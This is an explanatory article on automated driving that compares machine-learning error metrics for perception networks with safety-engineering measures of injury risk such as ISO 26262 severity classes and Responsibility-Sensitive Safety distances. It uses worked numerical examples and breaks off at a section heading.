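# Classifier error and injury risk in automated driving

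## How perception networks are scored and how road safety counts harm

Software steers, brakes and accelerates an automated vehicle for some or all of a trip. To do this, it needs continuously updated information about where the lane goes, what objects are nearby and how fast they are moving. Deep neural networks now supply much of this information. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which engineers adjust using labelled examples until the network's outputs agree with the labels.

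SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the vehicle drives itself under all conditions. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road. From Level 3, the driver may stop watching while the system is engaged, but at Level 3 must still be ready to take over.

Machine-learning engineers judge these systems by counting wrong outputs, while road-safety engineers count injuries and grade them by severity. Each group has its own precise terms, and both use the word "risk" but mean different things by it.

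### From sensor to steering

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, describe the standard design as a pipeline of sensing, perception, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene many times a second. Perception turns the raw data into a description of the scene. A frame is one such snapshot of the scene together with its perception output. The planner uses the description to choose the vehicle's motion, and the control module converts that motion into commands for the actuators (the steering, brakes and drive).

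The description is usually an object list. Each entry represents one road user or obstacle, and typically gives its class (car, cyclist, pedestrian), its position and size as a box in the vehicle's coordinates, its speed and heading, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network's output supports the entry. Some networks instead produce a segmentation map, which assigns a class to every pixel of the image.

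Lane centering is a simple example of the whole chain. Becker (2018) analysed a generic version for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. Sensors, mostly cameras in current cars, find the lane markings. A control module then computes the path the car should follow, which is often the middle of the lane but may be nearer the inside edge in a curve. The module compares this path with the car's actual position and heading, and converts the difference into a torque request to the steering system. The steering system combines the request with the driver's steering input and turns the front wheels. Some designs cap the torque, for instance at 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it.

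### Counting wrong labels

The simplest perception task is classification, in which the network receives an input, such as a small crop from a camera image, and returns a label. Engineers score the network with a loss function, which measures the difference between the predicted label and the true one. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, whatever the labels are.

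Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the general framework. Let X be the input and Y its true label, both random, and let h be the function that the network computes. The statistical risk of h is its expected loss:

R(h) = E[ L(h(X), Y) ]

Under 0-1 loss this expectation is simply the probability that the network mislabels an input drawn at random. That probability is the misclassification rate, and one minus it is the accuracy. Nobody knows the true distribution of road scenes, so in practice engineers collect m labelled samples and compute the empirical risk, the average loss over them:

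R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

If the samples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will later receive, the empirical risk approaches the expected risk as m grows. With few samples and a very flexible function, the two can differ greatly because the function may fit random quirks of its training data. Engineers therefore report the score on samples they kept out of training.

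A confusion matrix breaks the average up by true and predicted label. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 crops, 100 of which show a pedestrian, with these (invented) results:

| | Output: pedestrian | Output: no pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian present** | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| **No pedestrian present** | 10 false positives | 890 true negatives | 900 |
| **Total** | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

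The network got 30 labels wrong, so its misclassification rate is 3% and its accuracy is 97%. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that it found, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reported pedestrians that were real, 80 out of 90, or about 89%. With more classes, the table has more rows and columns, and each cell off the diagonal counts one kind of error, such as cyclists labelled as pedestrians.

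These figures depend on a confidence threshold that engineers choose. The network outputs a confidence for each crop, and the crop counts as a pedestrian if its confidence is above the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold finds 10 more pedestrians but adds 30 false positives. Recall rises to 90%, precision falls to about 69% (90 out of 130), and the misclassification rate rises to 5%.

### Counting wrong boxes

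On the road, a perception network must find objects as well as classify them, so testers have to match reported objects to real ones before they can score it. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) describes how they compare two object lists for the same moment, one from the perception system under test and one from a reference system treated as ground truth. A reported object that matches a reference object is a true positive, a reported object without a match is a false positive, and a reference object without a match is a false negative.

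Object detectors are scored without true negatives. A detector outputs a list of the objects it found, and there is no way to count all the places where a pedestrian was not. A misclassification rate in the strict sense needs that count in its denominator, so it cannot be calculated for a detector. Precision and recall are used instead because they need only true positives, false positives and false negatives.

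Testers often decide whether a predicted box matches a true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit, and a common threshold for a match is 0.5. For example, a car might be 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, seen from above. If the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward, the boxes share 6 of the 10 square metres they cover, so the IoU is 0.6 and the detection counts. If it is 1.5 metres too far forward, they share 5 of 11, the IoU is 0.45, and the tester records both a false positive and a false negative for the same car.

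Both predictions would pass under another rule. KITTI, a public collection of labelled driving data, uses overlap, while the tracking task of nuScenes, a similar collection, uses the distance between box centres, commonly with a limit of 2 metres. Both rules can fail for long vehicles. In an example from Hoss, the system detects only the rear end of a truck. The predicted box may then cover too little of the true box, and its centre may be too far from the true centre, for either rule to accept the match.

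Testers make many more such choices. If the rules allow only one match per object and the system reports a pedestrian twice, the second report counts as a false positive. A reference camera on a drone can see a cyclist whom a truck hides from the car's sensors, and testers have to decide whether to count that cyclist as a miss. Testers also exclude areas too far from the road to matter, and the boundary of an excluded area can fall between a detection and the object it matches. A recall figure therefore depends on the test rules as well as the network, and two published figures are comparable only if the tests used the same rules.

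Precision and recall still depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision removes that dependence by combining results across all thresholds. The tester sorts the detections of one class from most to least confident, works down the list, and records the precision so far at each correct detection. Suppose a recording contains four pedestrians and the detector makes four detections, of which the first, second and fourth on the list are correct. Precision at those three is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the pedestrian the detector missed contributes 0, so the average precision is 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which benchmarks smooth in somewhat different ways. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual headline number for a detector, is the mean of these values over all classes and, on some benchmarks, over several matching thresholds too.

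### What training minimises

Training does not directly optimize any of these scores. It changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which it finds from the slope of the loss. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a weight rarely flips a label. Counts of matched boxes have the same problem.

Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.51 when it is 0.6, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. With two classes, if the probability of the true class falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label becomes wrong and the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, while cross-entropy rises only from 0.67 to 0.71. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the label unchanged but still lowers the cross-entropy.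 Detectors add a term that penalises the numerical difference between the predicted and true position and size of the box. The textbook example is the squared difference.

Cross-entropy and the misclassification rate usually fall together during training, but the weights that minimize one may not minimize the other.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Road-safety engineers start with injury to people. Their main reference is ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Analysts describe hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. For lane centering, NHTSA lists five hazards, including too little steering correction to keep the car in its lane and an unexpected shutdown of the function.

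Whether a hazard injures anyone depends on the situation in which it occurs. A car drifting out of its lane is the same hazard at 30 km/h on an empty local road as at 120 km/h beside a concrete pillar, but the two are different hazardous events. For their study, NHTSA's analysts built 48 situations by combining vehicle speed, road type, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians, and rated the hazards in those situations.

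Risk in this field combines the probability of harm with its severity. Varshney defines it as the expected value of the cost of harm. Expected harm per hour or kilometre of driving is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its injury cost. Suppose an hour of driving carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a light injury, which has a cost of 1 unit, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a death, which has a cost of 1,000 units. Expected harm is then 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011 units per hour. The death accounts for most of this, although it is a hundred times less likely than the light injury.

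Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so trivial failures are not safety issues. Varshney also says that safety requires engineers to reduce both risk and epistemic uncertainty, meaning their ignorance of the probabilities themselves. This ignorance is greatest in rare and unexpected conditions.

The same paper contains the statistical definition of risk from earlier in this section, which is easy to confuse with the safety definition. In machine learning, "risk" is average loss per prediction. For example, the crop classifier above has an empirical risk of 0.03 under 0-1 loss. In safety engineering, "risk" is expected injury, measured as harm per unit of time or distance. "Average loss" and "expected harm" are less ambiguous names.

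### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales and look up the result in a table. The standard does not require them to calculate expected harm.

Severity, rated from S0 to S3, is an estimate of how badly the event could hurt one or more people. Exposure, rated from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability), is how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure itself occurs. In its worked examples, NHTSA gives E4 to situations that take up more than 10% of operating time. Controllability, rated from C0 to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Those people can include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver.

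The table turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. Hazards below A are rated QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough. Only S3 with E4 and C3 gives D, and lowering any one of these ratings by a step gives C. A hazard that could kill, but only in a very rare situation (E1) and with a driver who can normally cope (C2), is rated QM. NHTSA comments that the injury in such cases is no less severe, and that the low level reflects how rarely the situation arises or how easily people can control it.

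Automation affects the controllability rating most. NHTSA rated insufficient steering correction ASIL B where an attentive driver supervises the system, and ASIL D where the driver may be inattentive or has no duty to watch. One study it cites found that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, while others found that the driver's attention takes closer to 10 seconds to return to the road. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, so NHTSA cautiously assumed C3 for every hazard at Levels 4 and 5.

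For severity there is a medical yardstick. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades single injuries by their threat to life: 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 maximal, in practice usually fatal, with 0 for no injury. ISO 26262 offers the following link between the scales as one possible method:

| Class | Meaning | Probability of injury in the event |
|---|---|---|
| **S0** | No injuries | Less than 10% for AIS 1 or above |
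| **S1** | Light and moderate injuries | More than 10% for AIS 1 or above |
| **S2** | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than 10% for AIS 3 or above |
| **S3** | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, and fatal injuries | More than 10% for AIS 5 or above |

A collision belongs to the highest class whose condition it meets. For example, a collision with a 40% chance of some injury, a 15% chance of AIS 3 or above and a 4% chance of AIS 5 or above is S2. Engineers can take these percentages from injury risk curves, which give the probability of an injury of a stated severity at a given impact speed.

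ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) gives the example of glare that exceeds the limits of a highway system's front camera. The vehicle may misjudge the road even though no part has failed.

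## What the misclassification rate assumes about harm

Some classification errors on the road cause more harm than others, so a lower misclassification rate does not guarantee less injury, even when the rate and the expected harm are calculated from the same list of errors.

### Two sums over the same errors

A wrong label can cause injury only through what the vehicle does next, so the harm depends on the situation (the road layout, speeds, distances and road users at that moment) as well as on the error. In an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a detector that misses a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane loses exactly as much recall as one that misses a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

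Let h(s, w) be the extra harm that wrong output w causes in situation s, defined as the expected injury after the wrong output minus the expected injury after the right one. If the vehicle would have hit the car ahead even with perfect perception, the error adds no harm and h is zero.

Let r(s) be the number of times per hour that the network has to judge an object in situation s, and let p(w | s) be the probability that it then produces wrong output w. The expected harm per hour that perception errors add is

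H = Σₛ r(s) × Σ_w p(w | s) × h(s, w)

For example, if a vehicle meets a situation twice an hour, its network misses the object once in 1,000 times, and each miss adds 0.05 units of harm, that situation contributes 2 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0001 units per hour. The formula leaves out crashes that happen despite correct perception, because these are the same for every network in the same vehicle.

The misclassification rate in the same notation is

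M = Σₛ q(s) × Σ_w p(w | s)

where q(s) is the share of test samples that come from situation s. Both sums contain the same error probabilities and differ only in the weights. In H, an error has the weight r(s) × h(s, w). In M, it has the weight q(s), and harm does not appear.

### When the two rankings agree

Suppose every error causes the same extra harm h, and the test set contains situations in the same proportions as driving does. Then q(s) is r(s) divided by R, the total number of judgements per hour, and the first sum reduces to H = h × R × M. Expected harm is then proportional to the misclassification rate, so the network with the lower rate is always safer.

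If either condition fails on its own, some networks rank in opposite orders on the two measures. For example, suppose the test set is representative, but an error on a pedestrian ahead causes 10% more harm than an error on a parked car. If a network is changed so that it makes 105 fewer errors on parked cars and 100 more on pedestrians, its error count falls by 5. Harm, measured in parked-car errors, rises by 100 × 1.1 − 105 = 5. The new network therefore has a lower misclassification rate but causes more harm. If the difference in harm per error is smaller, more errors must be exchanged to produce the same reversal.

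The number of errors can also fall while harm rises if the test set does not match the mix of scenes on the road. Suppose all errors are equally harmful, but night scenes are half as common relative to day scenes in the test set as they are on the road. Each night-time error then represents twice as much driving as a daytime one. If a new classifier makes 150 fewer daytime errors and 100 more night-time errors, the total falls by 50, but harm rises by the equivalent of 50 daytime errors.

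The two measures rank all possible networks alike only if r(s) × h(s, w) / q(s) has the same value for every situation and every wrong output. This holds if all errors are equally harmful and the test set is representative. It also holds if the test set over-represents dangerous situations in exact proportion to their harm and all wrong outputs in the same situation are equally harmful. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* mentions an old proposal to adjust training data in a similar way, by making examples more common when errors on them are more serious. But whoever builds such a set must already know the harm of each error, so an engineer who has only the error count has to assume that harm is equal.

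The formula for H also adds up errors frame by frame, as if the harm of each were independent of the others. But fifty misses in a row are far worse than fifty scattered misses, because at 10 frames a second and 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during a single missed frame and 69 metres during fifty consecutive ones.

The other simplification is to treat the planner as fixed. A planner that approaches crossings more slowly reduces the harm from every missed pedestrian. It may also change how often dangerous situations arise. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, warn that an automated vehicle may behave so differently from human drivers that it meets dangerous situations more or less often than recordings of human traffic suggest. Such changes alter expected harm but not the misclassification rate on a fixed test set.

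### A worked example

Suppose two detectors process the same 100,000 objects, of which 100 are pedestrians in the vehicle's path. The other 99,900 are irrelevant to the drive, such as parked cars on the far side of a barrier. Neither detector reports objects that do not exist, so misses are the only errors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant objects missed (of 99,900)** | 1,000 | 400 |
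| **Pedestrians in the path missed (of 100)** | 1 | 5 |
| **All misses** | 1,001 | 405 |
| **Share of all objects missed** | 1.0% | 0.4% |

B makes about 60% fewer errors than A. But if missing an irrelevant object does no harm and missing a pedestrian always does the same amount of harm, B causes five times as much harm.

This result holds even if the irrelevant misses do a little harm. Suppose a missed pedestrian does 1 unit of harm and an irrelevant miss does c units. A's total harm is 1,000c + 1 and B's is 400c + 5, which are equal when c is 1/150. B is safer only if 150 irrelevant misses do more harm than one missed pedestrian.

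The test also includes too few missed pedestrians to measure the important difference well. If the two detectors were equally good at finding pedestrians, each of the six misses would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split of 5 to 1 or worse would occur about 22% of the time. The gap between 1,001 and 405 misses is far too large to be chance. A tester could therefore be nearly certain that B makes fewer errors and still be unsure which detector endangers more people.

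In this example, irrelevant objects outnumber pedestrians in the path 999 to 1. Provost and Fawcett use the same ratio to show that accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare, because a rule that always chooses the common class is 99.9% accurate. Here, a detector that labeled every object irrelevant would miss all 100 pedestrians but make only 100 errors, giving it a lower misclassification rate than either A or B.

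Provost and Fawcett point out that accuracy assumes equal costs for both kinds of error, and class shares that are constant and fairly balanced where the classifier will work. They replace it with expected cost, which for two classes is

(share of positives × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (share of negatives × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

This is the formula for H with only two kinds of error. In one example, negatives outnumber positives 5 to 1. If both errors cost the same, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if recall rises by at least 5 points. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, a rise of 0.2 points is enough. Changing the costs can therefore change which classifier is best, even when the classifiers themselves stay the same.

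### What a standard loss leaves out

Two costs, one for each type of error, are not enough for driving, because a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement and a missed pedestrian in the lane have the same true label and the same wrong output. Varshney makes this objection to machine learning in general. Common loss functions take only the true and predicted labels as inputs. They are "abstract distortions between true and predicted values" and do not measure loss of life or quality of life. Varshney argues that the function may also need the input X to reflect human cost, so that L(h(X), Y) becomes L(X, h(X), Y). The same error can then be treated as harmful for some inputs and trivial for others.

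In a vehicle, even that may not be enough. A single camera image shows roughly how far away a pedestrian is but not how fast the vehicle is moving, and the harm of a miss depends heavily on that speed. The situation s in the formula for H therefore has to include facts that the network never receives.

Varshney also objects to averages. The training data may have no samples from large parts of the input range because those inputs are rare. The network's output there depends on the model's built-in tendencies rather than on evidence. Rare inputs also have little influence on the average, so the network can score well on a test even if it performs badly on them.

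Each vehicle also meets only a limited number of cases, so its own error rate can be much higher than the long-run average. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the vehicle's path, and each vehicle meets 20 such pedestrians a year. About 18% of vehicles will miss at least one that year, which is a miss rate of 5% or more.

Minimising average loss reduces the risk component of safety, and Varshney considers it sufficient where errors do little harm and data are plentiful, as when a web portal chooses its top news story. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extend the argument to machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. These machines have so many possible outcomes that listing them is nearly impossible, and asking people to rate the harm of each is harder still. Training samples cover very little of that range. Varshney and Alemzadeh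 suggest estimating severity from data rather than from people's ratings.

This difficulty limits the argument against the misclassification rate. The argument shows that the rate leaves out a necessary factor, h, but nobody has a complete table of h to replace the rate.

### The same miss with different results

Simulation can at least fill in single entries of that table. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulated a car with automatic emergency braking approaching a stationary car. Radar covered the last 30 metres. Beyond that range, the brake controller relied on a camera and an image classifier.

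The researchers varied the starting speed up to 40 mph and the starting distance up to 60 metres, and analysed each combination with a classifier that was always right and with one that was always wrong. They call the set of combinations that were safe with the first classifier but ended in a collision with the second the "region of uncertainty". Outside this region, h is zero for collisions, because the car either stops in time or crashes regardless of the classifier's output.

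They then looked inside the region for images that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, really did get wrong. When it failed to recognise the car ahead, the results included these:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Result of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No collision |
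| 28 mph | 50 m | No collision |

At 25 mph, a five-metre difference in starting distance was enough to make one misclassification end in a collision and another what the researchers call "benign". Distance alone does not predict the result, since the classifier's error at 35 metres was harmless at almost the same speed.

In the approach at 27 mph from 45 metres, the simulated vehicle avoided the collision when the car ahead was moved sideways in the picture until the classifier recognised it. This comes close to measuring h directly, because speed and distance stayed the same while the classifier's output changed from wrong to right. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but the error had no effect because the brake controller did not use the camera at that range.

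In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) concluded that "not all misclassifications are made equal". They argued that engineers should search for errors that make the whole vehicle violate a requirement, such as keeping at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and use them in training.

In their own experiment, they trained a small network to recognise cows on the road with 95% accuracy and connected it to the brakes of a simulated car. They then found cases in which the car hit the cow, and retrained the network with misclassified images added. The retrained versions reached about 92% accuracy on validation images and still failed to prevent a collision in a difficult configuration. However, they detected the cow earlier, so the car braked earlier and hit it at a lower speed, even though measured accuracy was no higher. This was a preliminary experiment with one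 kind of obstacle, and the two accuracy figures may not be strictly comparable.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) argues that maximising recall and ignoring false alarms is not always the best correction to the misclassification rate, though designers of safety-critical systems usually do this. In the paper's example, a car must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop there otherwise, so both a miss and a false alarm break a requirement. The paper describes the connection between the standard metrics and requirements on the whole vehicle as "not well understood".

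### The worst-case bound

The best objection to all this is that the distribution of harm ceases to matter once errors are rare enough. Let E be the number of errors per hour and h_max the greatest extra harm that a single error can cause. Then

H ≤ E × h_max

For any network and any mix of situations, the expected harm added by perception errors is at most the misclassification rate, E, times the maximum harm a single error can cause. The added harm therefore goes to zero as E does. On this view, engineers can ignore severity and keep reducing the error rate.

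The inequality is correct, but its usefulness depends on how small E has to be. Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German motorways have about one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours. At 10 frames a second, that is one crash per 4.68 billion frames. In the worst case, every frame that contains an error leads to such a crash, so to guarantee the human rate by this bound, the network may make only about 2 errors in 10 billion frames.

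No practical test could confirm a rate as low as one error in 4.68 billion frames. Even if all frames were statistically independent, testers would need about three times that many without a single error for 95% confidence, which is 14 billion frames or 390,000 hours of recording. The reference labels would also have to be almost perfect, because at this error rate a few labelling mistakes per billion frames would outnumber the classifier's own errors.

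Real detectors are very far from this level, and most of their errors are much less harmful than the worst case. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, an academic lidar detector with a recall of about 90%, on 25,200 recorded frames. They counted a miss as severe if it would change the planner's safety decision and could lead to a severe or fatal collision. They assumed that the vehicle ahead was standing still and the automated vehicle was driving at the speed limit. They found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. By comparison, a recall of 90% would mean about 2,500 missed objects even if the frames contained only one object each on average.

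Even those 17 frames are about three million times as many as the bound would allow. A production vehicle with several kinds of sensor should do much better than a single academic detector, as Oboril and colleagues say, but its error rate would have to be more than a million times lower to meet the bound. Engineers can reach a given level of safety at a much higher error rate if they know which errors are dangerous and remove those first.

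The bound also doesn't help in choosing between two imperfect networks. If a missed pedestrian in the worked example causes 1 unit of harm and an irrelevant miss causes none, the bound is 1,001 units for detector A and 405 for detector B. The actual harm is 1 unit for A and 5 for B, so an engineer who chose by the bound would choose the more dangerous detector.

An object detector can contribute to harm even when it has zero counted errors. Under common matching rules, a car can count as correctly detected when its predicted box is a metre too far forward. A planner can then cause harm by leaving too small a gap because of the misplaced box.

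### When better accuracy brings better safety

A more modest defense of the misclassification rate is that accuracy and safety usually improve together, though this isn't guaranteed in general. Given a fixed planner and a representative test set, a lower error rate cannot come with higher expected harm in two cases. In the first case, the new network makes no kind of error more often than the old one in any situation, and no error is beneficial. Provost and Fawcett apply the same standard when misclassification costs are unknown, calling one classifier better than another only if it is better across the whole range of possible settings. In the second case, every kind of error falls by the same proportion in every situation. If better training data halves them all, for example, expected harm also halves.

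Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence for the reply in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 16 lidar detectors in turn in the same vehicle in the CARLA simulator, where it drove 36 urban routes of about 1.5 kilometres each in dense traffic. Higher average precision was associated with fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.90 in absolute value across the 16 detectors. This is useful because computing the offline scores took about four minutes, while driving the routes took three days per detector.

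A correlation of 0.90 leaves about 18% of the variation in collision counts unexplained. When the researchers gave nearby objects more weight in the average precision, the correlation rose to 0.955, which leaves about 9% unexplained. Distance is a crude proxy for harm, but including it cut the unexplained variation roughly in half.

The experiment's design also favoured agreement between offline scores and collision counts. Schreier and colleagues took both from the same drives, so both covered the same situations in the same proportions. All 16 detectors worked with the same planner, which Schreier and colleagues name as a limit on how far the result generalises. The detectors were eight designs, each at two stages of training, and further training probably reduces errors of nearly every kind, which is close to proportional improvement. It is harder to tell which of two well-trained detectors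 is safer when they have similar scores but different weaknesses, and a correlation over a wide range of quality is little help. The study also counted collisions without grading them by injury.

Ordinary performance scores can stay high even when a perception system makes a dangerous error. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception, reports that ordinary scores correlate strongly with safety in most scenarios. In one scenario, however, the system never detects a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the system detects other objects well. The proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the car approaches.

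Weighting objects by their relevance to driving can also change how detectors rank. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, compared nine detectors on nuScenes and gave more weight to objects that were close, approaching or otherwise likely to affect the drive. In several settings, the detectors that ranked best by the standard measure were no longer preferable. The choice of weights therefore matters, but this does not show that the new ranking predicts fewer crashes. Ceccarelli (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, concedes that there is little evidence so far that attention to relevant objects makes driving safer, but reports partial support from tests in which filtering objects by relevance as well as confidence made dangerous trajectories less likely.

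Results for planners are similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores from recorded data with results from closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle acts on the planner's output and the scene responds. One traditional score, the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with driving performance. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should mean better driving, but this one was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.43). A simulation-based score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners, although the planner that ranked third on that score came fifth in the closed-loop test.

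## Which errors change the driving decision, and metrics that pick them out

A perception error adds no harm if the vehicle drives exactly as it would have without the error. Testers can therefore set aside many errors without estimating injuries, by checking whether each error changed the planner's decision. Oboril and colleagues define what counts as a changed decision, and several perception metrics are based on the same idea in different ways.

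### Type I and Type II errors

Oboril and colleagues classify an error as Type I if it overstates danger and Type II if it understates danger. Type I errors include false positives and reports that a car ahead is closer or slower than it is. Type II errors include missing the car entirely or reporting it as farther away or faster than it is.

An error is safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision. A Type I error does this by triggering an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking on an empty road. A Type II error does it by preventing a manoeuvre the vehicle needs or making the braking too weak. A safety-relevant error is also severe if it can cause a collision of class S2 or S3. As a first estimate, Oboril and colleagues put a collision in these classes when the speeds of the two road users differ by more than 30 km/h at impact. They warn that this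 estimate ignores secondary collisions, which may be worse.

Whether a safety-relevant error ends in a collision depends on the traffic. Oboril and colleagues call a situation potentially dangerous if a perception error in it will cause a collision. For a missed object, the simplest case is a stationary car ahead. For a false alarm, the simplest case is a car following too closely to react when the automated vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there.

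### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

To apply these definitions, a tester needs to know what safety decision the planner would make in each frame. Oboril and colleagues take it from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) summarises RSS in five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not force your right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

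RSS turns the rules into distances. When one car follows another, the safe distance is the gap that lets the follower stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

d_RSS = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

Here v_r is the follower's speed, v_f is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the follower's response time. During that time, the follower might accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the car ahead brakes at b_f at most. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

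Suppose the follower drives at 50 km/h, takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and that both cars brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 21 metres if the car ahead is standing still, 9 metres if it is also travelling at 50 km/h, and zero if it is travelling at 70 km/h.

A Type II error is then safety-relevant if

d_per > d_RSS > d_real

where d_per is the distance that the system perceives and d_real is the true one. The vehicle is too close, but the planner calculates that it is not. For an object that the system misses entirely, d_per is infinite. For Type I errors the two distances change places.

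The size of an error has little to do with whether it is safety-relevant. If the safe distance is 21 metres, reporting a stationary car at 22 metres when it is at 20 is safety-relevant. Reporting it at 80 metres when it is at 40 is not, because the planner does not need to brake yet at either distance.

The inequality leaves out some errors that the definition behind it includes. If the system reports a stationary car at its correct distance of 15 metres but with a speed of 50 km/h, the planner calculates a safe distance of 9 metres and does not brake, although the vehicle needs 21 metres. This error changes the decision, but the inequality does not count it because d_per equals d_real. Oboril and colleagues treat speed and distance errors as negligible compared with outright misses in the motorway traffic they study.

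### Four hard cases

If a network labels a car as a truck, 0-1 loss counts this as a full error, but the planner keeps the same gap as it would with the correct label, provided the position, size and speed are right. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) leave the class out of their safety requirement, reasoning that a vehicle should avoid hitting objects of any class.

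That argument holds only if the class doesn't affect where the planner expects the object to go. Volk and colleagues quote the US accident investigators' preliminary report on a fatal 2018 crash, in which the software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, "with varying expectations of future travel path".

The same issue is more serious when the classifier labels a pedestrian as a pole. If the pedestrian is standing in the lane, the planner brakes for either, so the wrong label doesn't change the decision. If the pedestrian is walking towards the kerb, a planner that treats poles as stationary will maintain speed, and at urban speeds the error may well be severe. A planner that extrapolates every object's measured motion, whatever its label, might still brake in time.

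If a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h behind a car doing 70 km/h, the safe distance in the example above is zero, so the network's failure to detect that car cannot be safety-relevant at any distance. If the car ahead slows to 50 km/h, the safe distance grows to 9 metres and missing it at 8 metres becomes safety-relevant, though the miss does no harm unless the gap then closes.

The last case is a phantom object. It may trigger no action if it appears in the neighbouring lane, but in the vehicle's own lane it can trigger emergency braking. That makes it relevant to safety, though a collision still requires another vehicle close behind. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s², a false alarm lasting one second can cause an S2 or S3 collision only if the following car is less than 20 metres away. They conclude that in their motorway recordings, false alarms matter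 less for safety than misses. This may not hold in dense city traffic, where vehicles follow more closely but also drive more slowly.

### Dependence on the planner and the test rules

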